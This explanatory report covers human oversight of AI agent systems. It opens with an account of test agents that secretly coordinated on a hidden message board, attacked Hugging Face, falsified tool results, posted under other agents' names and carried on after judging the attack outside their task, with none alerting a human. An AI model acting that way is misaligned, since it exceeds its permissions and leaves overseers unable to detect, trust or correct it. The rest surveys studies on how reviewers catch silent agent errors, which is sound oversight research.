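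OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to contradict the 7%, but both could be true. OpenAI may mean different logs, or that no agent changed a log after it was written. The investigators saw no such changes either. But if a tool returns a false result, even an accurate log of it misleads the reader. A dashboard's list of recorded actions is therefore reliable only if the agents cannot interfere with the tools that report the results.

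Any agent could also post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. By the end of that day, 19 agents had introduced digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the week's total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could usually confirm a sender by finding the message in that agent's transcript, but a dashboard that copied the names without this check would have repeated any false ones.

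### What the agents' reasoning revealed

Despite these gaps, the records show why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they hoped to find out there how this check worked. Press reports often described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but the agents had found a way to generate the answers within hours of meeting on the board.

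The evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analysis agent found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent's assignment was mentioned by 25, and 21 wanted to help the group. The analysis agent judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but most agents mentioned both that and the scorer, so the difference is partly one of emphasis.

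The agents feared a check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. A list of their actions would have shown them working for days after they had the answers, with no apparent purpose. Their reasoning explains the extra work, because it shows that they believed the check existed.

It also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none did. That count is uncertain because other agents may have considered it without writing it down.

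The investigators had two advantages over an ordinary company. They could read the agents' original reasoning, while most customers receive a summary at best. The agents also apparently made no effort to disguise their reasoning, though they worked hard to disguise their actions. Agents that expected someone to check their reasoning might have written less openly.

### Warnings during the incident

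OpenAI received warnings at the time, but they didn't show what investigators later pieced together. The table draws on the company's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting unauthorised internet access | The leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
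| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Repairs erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of access rights | Staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights, is the most instructive. Staff found the hidden channel while agents were using it but let the test continue. A more detailed display might not have changed this, because staff already knew about the channel and apparently did not recognise its importance.

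OpenAI had automatic monitors for written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI had by then improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so the incident is not an independent test of them. The claim also doesn't cover how many false alarms they would raise. Under a new rule, which addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly, staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

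The investigation was too slow to help during the attack. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The investigators' first full day at OpenAI was 19 days later, and they published their report on 26 August. No live display could have reproduced their work on motives and chains of assignments, which took days of repeated analysis and correction.

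A live display could have shown a simpler measure, the number of agents reading other agents' messages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so any number above zero would have been a warning, even if nobody had interpreted the messages. But OpenAI would have had to be monitoring that service for this purpose beforehand.

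### From a hacking test to a complaints desk

The frequency of this behaviour in a hacking test is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary businesses. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days, and had switched off safeguards that its customers' systems use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

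The earlier incidents are closer to office work. In May, during training, an agent tried to get around its restrictions because it had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Business agents also run into missing files and tasks they cannot complete, and they often share storage. These two agents were still in training and lacked the usual safeguards, so the examples show how such contact can begin but not how common it is.

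At the retailer, the same gaps could arise without any agent trying to cheat. The intake agent might save "damage confirmed" in the customer's file, and the policy agent might read this note when the customer complains again a month later. A dashboard that shows only direct messages between agents would omit the note, even though it may determine whether the customer gets a second refund. The retailer can close this gap by recording in the interaction history everything that agents read from and write to shared files. To check the payment, it can compare the agent's entry "€80 paid" with the payment company's log, which the agents cannot edit.

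## Whether people catch errors by reading a trace

A dashboard can record a run accurately and still fail if the overseer, the person who watches the agents and can correct or stop them, doesn't notice an agent's mistake. Overreliance means accepting an agent's wrong output as right. A trace should reduce overreliance by giving the overseer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

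*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. The screen shows the agent's plan, a line of text for every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

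### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser, so a wrong result was a failure by both the participant and the agent. The counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
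| List all tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family saves with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was consistent but wrong, so the participant could have caught the mistake only by checking the cart.

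The errors in the aquarium task were less obvious. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

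Many participants looked at the final result first and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses silent errors, which by definition don't look odd. Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

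Participants found the full trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows. XAgen, a tool for less technical users, also uses this format. The cited summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The requirements list stated what had to be true for the answer to be right and ticked off what the agent had done. Below that, it listed the agent's assumptions, for example, that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

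| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the requirements list, but its lead over the flowchart was only six judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants spent over two minutes longer with the list, and the extra time could have helped them as much as the format did.

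The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This is weak evidence, because wrong answers also tend to come from sensible-looking steps. Suppose the steps look sensible for 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are wrong. Seeing sensible steps then raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to only 53%:

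0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53.

A flowchart makes this problem worse because it shows the order of the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. For the €80 refund, the boxes would read "summarise complaint", "find rule", "approve" and "pay", just as they would for a correct refund for a damaged parcel.

Screenshots and citations had a similar effect. Some participants took the presence of evidence as proof, even when they had not opened all of it. LLM judges made a comparable mistake in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), where they treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign that an agent had succeeded.

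Leaving out the process entirely would not solve the problem, because some participants caught errors by noticing a missing step, such as the agent never checking whether the people recommending a hike had children. Others felt lost with the requirements list and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary.

### Faster checks and the same number of catches

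For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements list with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking a line opened the relevant text or screenshot.

Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web.

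| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data, so that researchers can compare effects on seconds with effects on ratings. For two groups of equal size, it is

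g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the new and the old display, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. J is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the confidence ratings, the difference is 1.18 points and the typical spread is 1.34, which gives 0.88. Multiplying by a J of 0.96 gives 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

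With only 12 participants, the study's intervals are wide. The true effect on time could be anything from a large reduction to a slight increase, and the effect on accuracy anything from a large improvement to a moderate decline. The interval for the rise in confidence just excludes zero, but the true rise could be trivial or very large. The rise is also one of several comparisons in the study, and making several comparisons makes it more likely that at least one looks large by chance.

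The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They also spent 41 fewer seconds per caught error. However, samples this small could easily miss a real improvement in catching errors. Researchers would need roughly 375 judgements of wrong answers per display to reliably detect a rise from 54% to 64% in the share caught.

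Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to false confidence. They filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a tick. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. The tool picks out the web pages an agent relied on, about two of the five it typically visits, and opens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people from a university used it on four tasks and a plain trace with links on another four. Tasks they completed correctly took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the plain trace. Across all tasks, their average confidence was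 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with the plain trace. When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the plain trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations for readers who cannot check

Participants in these studies could visit the websites and do the task again. An overseer often can't, because the facts are missing or the subject is too difficult for her. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately created this situation by having high-school graduates judge a model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25.

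| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The right-hand column follows from Palod and colleagues' published accuracy figures. They conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their data support this better for the one-sided argument than for the full reasoning, which mainly led people to accept more correct answers. Showing arguments on both sides seems most useful for catching errors, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

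A dashboard could easily use this idea. Next to the policy agent's reason for the €80 refund, it could show the strongest argument against the refund, for instance that the customer had sent no photo of the damage. But a model that writes this argument from the trace alone may, like an LLM judge, fail to notice that the summary is wrong.

### Silent errors that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines the same weakness in programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to work on six short functions with a coding agent. Automatic checks tested each function, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic behaviour. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment explained the problem.

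| Agent's code | Automatic checks | Errors found and fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | No error to find | Not reported |
| Silent error | Pass | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4.13 |
| Visible failure | Fail | No comparable rate | Not reported |

Visible failures have no comparable rate because participants could not continue until the checks passed. Participants missed 43 silent errors (middle row), and in 34 of these cases rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the error, so an employer could not have used it to decide which work to review again.

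The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored refunds, and nine of 12 participants found the error. In another, the code wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, and only one of 12 found the error. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks.

### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and finding the error

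Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful participants believe they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the error.

In the billing task, a participant could do a lot of checking without exposing the error. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would probably not reveal that the code ignores refunds. A test with a cancelled charge sounds relevant but would probably miss the error too. A charge of €50 followed by a refund of €50 does reveal it, because the total should be zero and the code returns 50. The participant still has to notice that 50 is wrong. The table follows the 71 silent errors through these stages.

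| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| At least one check concerned a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28. Few tasks failed because participants did nothing. Tasks failed most often because participants checked in general terms and never asked what specifically could be wrong. In five tasks, they had the evidence in front of them but misread it.

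Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had found the silent error than their ratings of confidence. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they found the error and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because someone who always gives high ratings is not necessarily more careful than someone who gives low ones.

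Measures of activity were less helpful. Participants who found the error spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into repairs. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the two groups. A company that counts a manager's clicks on the dashboard would therefore learn little about whether she catches errors.

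Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards, mostly because they chose better checks and understood the results. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a complaints manager who has just dealt with a crashed payment service may read the next refund carefully and the one after it much less carefully.

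### From one agent to several

The exact percentages from these studies should not be applied to a multi-agent dashboard, because participants judged short tasks, knew that researchers were watching, and usually saw at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. If 98 of 100 refunds are correct, a manager has less reason to look closely and would probably miss a larger share of the errors. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said they stopped checking an agent after it had done well several times.

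Most participants were also experienced computer users, and many knew AI agents well. In the programming study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So a complaints specialist might catch more errors in refunds than an engineer who works with agents every day, if the specialist can see the customer's message.

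Only the first Magentic-UI study required participants to divide their attention among several agents. Participants also judged the work only after it was finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers, too, mostly review an agent's work afterwards and do little live monitoring. These experiments don't show whether people can spot a silent error on a moving display in time to stop a payment. More broadly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often assume findings about reviewing AI suggestions also hold for agents that act on their own, but have rarely tested this.

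The way people go wrong is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the kind of evidence they see, and a multi-agent system adds more misleading evidence. In the refund run, the policy agent's reason agrees with the intake agent's summary, and the payment agrees with the policy agent's decision. All three entries rest on the intake agent's reading of the complaint, so the second and third only repeat the first, but an overseer could take them as three separate confirmations.

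Research on agent failures suggests that such chains are common enough to matter. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) deliberately caused tool failures and found that in 6% to 26% of the affected runs, the agent ended by confidently stating something it had made up. The agents usually accepted the faulty data when they first saw it, so the trace would show no retry or other sign of trouble. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, and describes how a security measure that one agent leaves out can stay missing through the later stages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 300 traces in which agents ignored evidence or did not pass it on to those who needed it. An overseer who follows only the messages between agents will not see the evidence an agent failed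 to pass on.

### Assumptions, gaps and outside evidence

The studies support a display that starts with the outcome and lets the overseer open the relevant part of the trace. It should list the requirements for a correct result and the agents' assumptions, and distinguish requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agents found no evidence. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued this information, and one preferred the requirements list because the other two displays did not show what the agent had failed to find.

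An empty evidence list can also be informative. Zhang, Hwang and Nam describe an agent that named the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia without opening any web page to support its answer. A reader shown only the answer couldn't tell this. If the display also has a place for evidence, the reader can see that it is empty and that the answer may be right but nothing on the screen supports it.

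The source of each tick on the checklist matters more than the layout. If the dashboard ticks items based on the agents' own account, it repeats their mistakes and makes them look more official.

| Requirement or assumption | List based on the agents' trace | List based on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reported damage | Met: "arrived damaged" | Contradicted: the customer wrote that the parcel was late |
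| There is evidence of damage | No entry | Not found: no photo and no returned goods |
| The complaint fits its category | No entry | Assumed: there is no category for late parcels |
| The refund follows the rule | Met: full price for damaged goods | Unknown until someone settles whether the goods were damaged |
| The payment went through | Met: "€80 paid" | Met: the payment company's log shows €80 |

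The last row would have solved the pizza case, where the log and the cart disagreed about what the agent had done. It does not solve the refund case, because the agent did pay €80. People need independent evidence about the point in dispute, which in the refund case is what happened to the parcel.

Software can automate some of this work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a program that writes a list of criteria for a task and scores the agent's process and outcome separately. When a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence, which is the right rule for the cart. For the refund, the program would also need the customer's original message, and its list could still omit the decisive requirement. Researchers wrote the lists by hand in the Magentic-UI studies, so an automatic version may work less well.

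People who know what a correct result looks like can also catch errors that automatic checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while most of the tests and health checks kept passing. The figure comes from one system and covers only failures that somebody eventually noticed, not those that remained hidden. Still, it suggests that the dashboard should show the finished product, such as the refund and the letter to the customer, as well as the steps that led to it.

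The most useful addition for the retailer may still be showing the customer's message beside the intake agent's summary, which requires no model to judge anything. No experiment has yet shown how many more errors reviewers would catch with such a display. The retailer could find out by planting wrong refunds in a test queue and counting how many the reviewer stops, which would be more informative than asking her how confident she feels.

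## How many agents one person can watch

Most of these experiments asked people to judge one finished task at a time, but the retailer's overseer may have 20 agents running at once. Any agent she isn't looking at can go wrong without her noticing. Researchers studied this problem with robots and drones long before language models could act as agents. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one operator can control effectively.

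### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can deal with NT/IT others, so

fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

This assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT), during which a vehicle needs help but doesn't get it:

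fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Suppose an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes, each intervention takes 4 minutes, and the agent waits 2 minutes for it. The first formula gives 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. The second gives 20/6 + 1 = 4.3, so about four.

Six agents would also leave the overseer no spare time, because six 4-minute interventions fill the whole 24-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep her busy for 16 of every 24 minutes, or 67%.

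Measurements of fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage at once, vary widely with the task. Cummings and Mitchell list experiments in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task with simulated ground robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. No single number from this research will therefore apply to a complaints desk.

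### Four drones and an operator who didn't notice

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew themselves, but unexpected events forced the operator to change the plan seven times in one session and 13 times in the other.

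The main cause of delay was operators not noticing a problem. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked out and entered a solution and 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone. Including all the waiting lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operators used.

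The 36% drop occurred with the most automated display, where the drones fired on their own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate help. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is tentative, but a dashboard full of suggestions for improving the workflow could easily distract people from agents that need help in the same way.

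### Where language-model agents differ from drones

The formulas assume identical vehicles with independent tasks, but in the refund run the payment agent can't act until the policy agent decides, so one unanswered question holds up both. Dependence can also help the overseer, because correcting the intake agent's summary in time prevents later errors.

A more serious problem is that nobody can measure an agent's neglect time if its errors don't show on the dashboard. An operator can see on the map when a drone drifts off course. But when the intake agent wrote "arrived damaged", its performance fell below any reasonable threshold and the dashboard stayed green. If the overseer never notices the error, the waiting time is infinite and the formula gives a fan-out of one.

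Agents also don't necessarily wait for the overseer. A drone may circle until someone gives it a new target, but the payment agent pays at once unless the retailer builds in a pause for approval, and each pause adds to the overseer's queue.

Interventions can also take much longer than 4 minutes. The experts who labelled failures for the Who&When benchmark needed about 27 minutes per failure. With that interaction time and a neglect time of 20 minutes, the fan-out is 1.7, before accounting for any waiting time.

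Software agents, however, are easy to manage in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when each robot needs its own commands, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, but that sending one command to many robots lets one person control more of them. If the retailer runs 50 copies of the intake agent, adding a category for late parcels to their shared instructions corrects all 50. But Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group control makes it harder to observe and direct individual agents. He also found that the older formulas are too optimistic, partly because neglect time combines what a robot can do alone with how people choose to divide their attention.

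### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

The operators who overlooked a drone in trouble had lost situation awareness, which is usually defined as having three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An overseer might see that the policy agent has approved €80, understand that this is a full refund for damage, and foresee that the money will leave the account within a second.

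*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) turns these levels into a model of what an agent's display should contain. Transparency is a property of the display, distinct from the overseer's situation awareness.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | Refund €80 |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The rule for damaged goods applies |
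| 3 | Expected results, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Complaint settled, but "damaged" may be the wrong category |

Jessie Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an overseer may need to see only an agent's proposed action and its expected result. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since a clear view of an unreliable agent should reduce it.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* on college students who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. The students completed three blocks of eight missions, and the display showed the basic plan, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons, predictions and the uncertainty of those predictions.

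The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that participants performed best with the fullest display. They were also better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and they neither took longer to respond nor reported a higher workload. In a replication by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, the fullest display again gave the best performance without a higher workload, but people took longer to respond. Slower responses matter when one person has several agents to watch. If reading the extra information adds one minute to each intervention in the example above, the fan-out falls from 4.3 to 3.9.

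More detail can also make people worse at catching bad advice. The same review describes an experiment in which software called RoboLeader recommended new routes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as "dense fog ahead" made them less likely to accept bad advice without checking. Adding the age of the information, for example "1 hour", removed the benefit. Participants may not have known whether to change route because of an hour-old report of fog or ignore it.

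These results probably overstate what the second level can do for language-model agents. The researchers controlled both what the simulated agent recommended and the reasons it gave, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* quotes a developer who said that 10% of the time his agent was wrong, and very confident, about why it had done something. The third level has a similar weakness, because an agent can't display doubts that another agent didn't report.

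### Most alerts are false when faults are rare

An overseer with many agents can let software decide which steps deserve her attention. Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 steps a day, of which 10 are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct alerts and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

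9 / (9 + 99.9) = 8.3%.

If each alert takes two minutes to check, the overseer spends 218 minutes, more than three and a half hours, finding nine of the ten faults, and she gets no alert for the tenth.

| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 3 h 38 min |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% | 3 h 40 min |
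| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 38 min |

Reducing false alerts frees three hours of the overseer's day, while catching more faults barely changes their workload. A company buying a detector should therefore ask about its false alerts before its catch rate.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the number of agents. An overseer who spends 70% of an eight-hour day on alerts from the first detector can cover about 15,400 steps, or roughly 30 agents that take 500 steps each. This is far more than the four in the fan-out example because she looks only at what the detector flags. The limit also depends on her handling each alert in two minutes. Participants in the Magentic-UI study needed around four minutes to catch a wrong answer, which would halve the number of agents.

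Computer security teams already work under these conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also report that 71% of security centre professionals experience burnout, and that someone who is good at sorting alerts may still lack the knowledge to resolve them. For example, if a bank's agent rejects a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether it made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client.

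### How developers ration their attention

Software developers already supervise agents every day, mostly by reviewing finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. While an agent worked, the developers noticed trouble mainly from rough signs, such as an unusually long run.

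They did much of their work before the agent started. They listed files it must not delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces to test separately. Small changes are quicker to check, which shortens the interaction time in the formula. Correcting an agent halfway through was often a waste of time. One developer said that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. Each new attempt also needed a full review, because the agent might have changed something else.

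Developers gave more attention to work with higher stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. They relied on shortcuts to review work between these extremes.

| Shortcut | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan | Following the agent's actions | The agent may not have kept to the plan |
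| Check the test results | Reading the code | The tests may not cover the mistake |
| Skim the output and explanations | Reading them in full | A silent error looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The reviewer can't recognise a mistake |

One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing two agents is better than asking one agent twice, but different models can share a misconception. Both agents would also misjudge a complaint if both received the wrong summary.

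Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is reasonable because one person has limited attention to divide among agents. But their participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked at one large technology company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents can now run for hours or days. Checking only at the end of such a long run is much riskier, because a mistake in the first hour can affect everything after it.

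### Approval fatigue and fading skills

The shortcuts may become more dangerous the longer someone uses them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two papers are not fully independent.

They argue first that people who approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, these reviewers also lose practice in the task itself, because the agent now does it. A complaints specialist who has not decided a refund in a year may no longer recognise an odd one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Operators have to step in for the rare difficult cases, but automation has taken away the routine work that would have prepared them.

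Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, a tired overseer's careless approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later overseers less careful.

The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and studies of chatbots, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how an overseer's ability to catch errors changes over months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often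 in the middle of a long plan.

Several of their remedies would be worthwhile even if the decline is small. Reviewers could work in shifts, software could check whatever needs no judgement, and agents could submit related actions together instead of interrupting the reviewer for each one. The company could also plant known errors and give anyone who misses them a break or different work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

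The best remedy in the refund case is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the agent's. After reading the customer's message, she would write down €6, so the agent's €80 would surprise her. But she would have to do this for every refund she checks, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

### Letting another model review first

A company that can't spare this time could have another model do the first review. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a free dashboard with such a reviewer built in. The screen shows an office where each agent has a desk, and clicking a desk opens that agent's activity, files and timeline.

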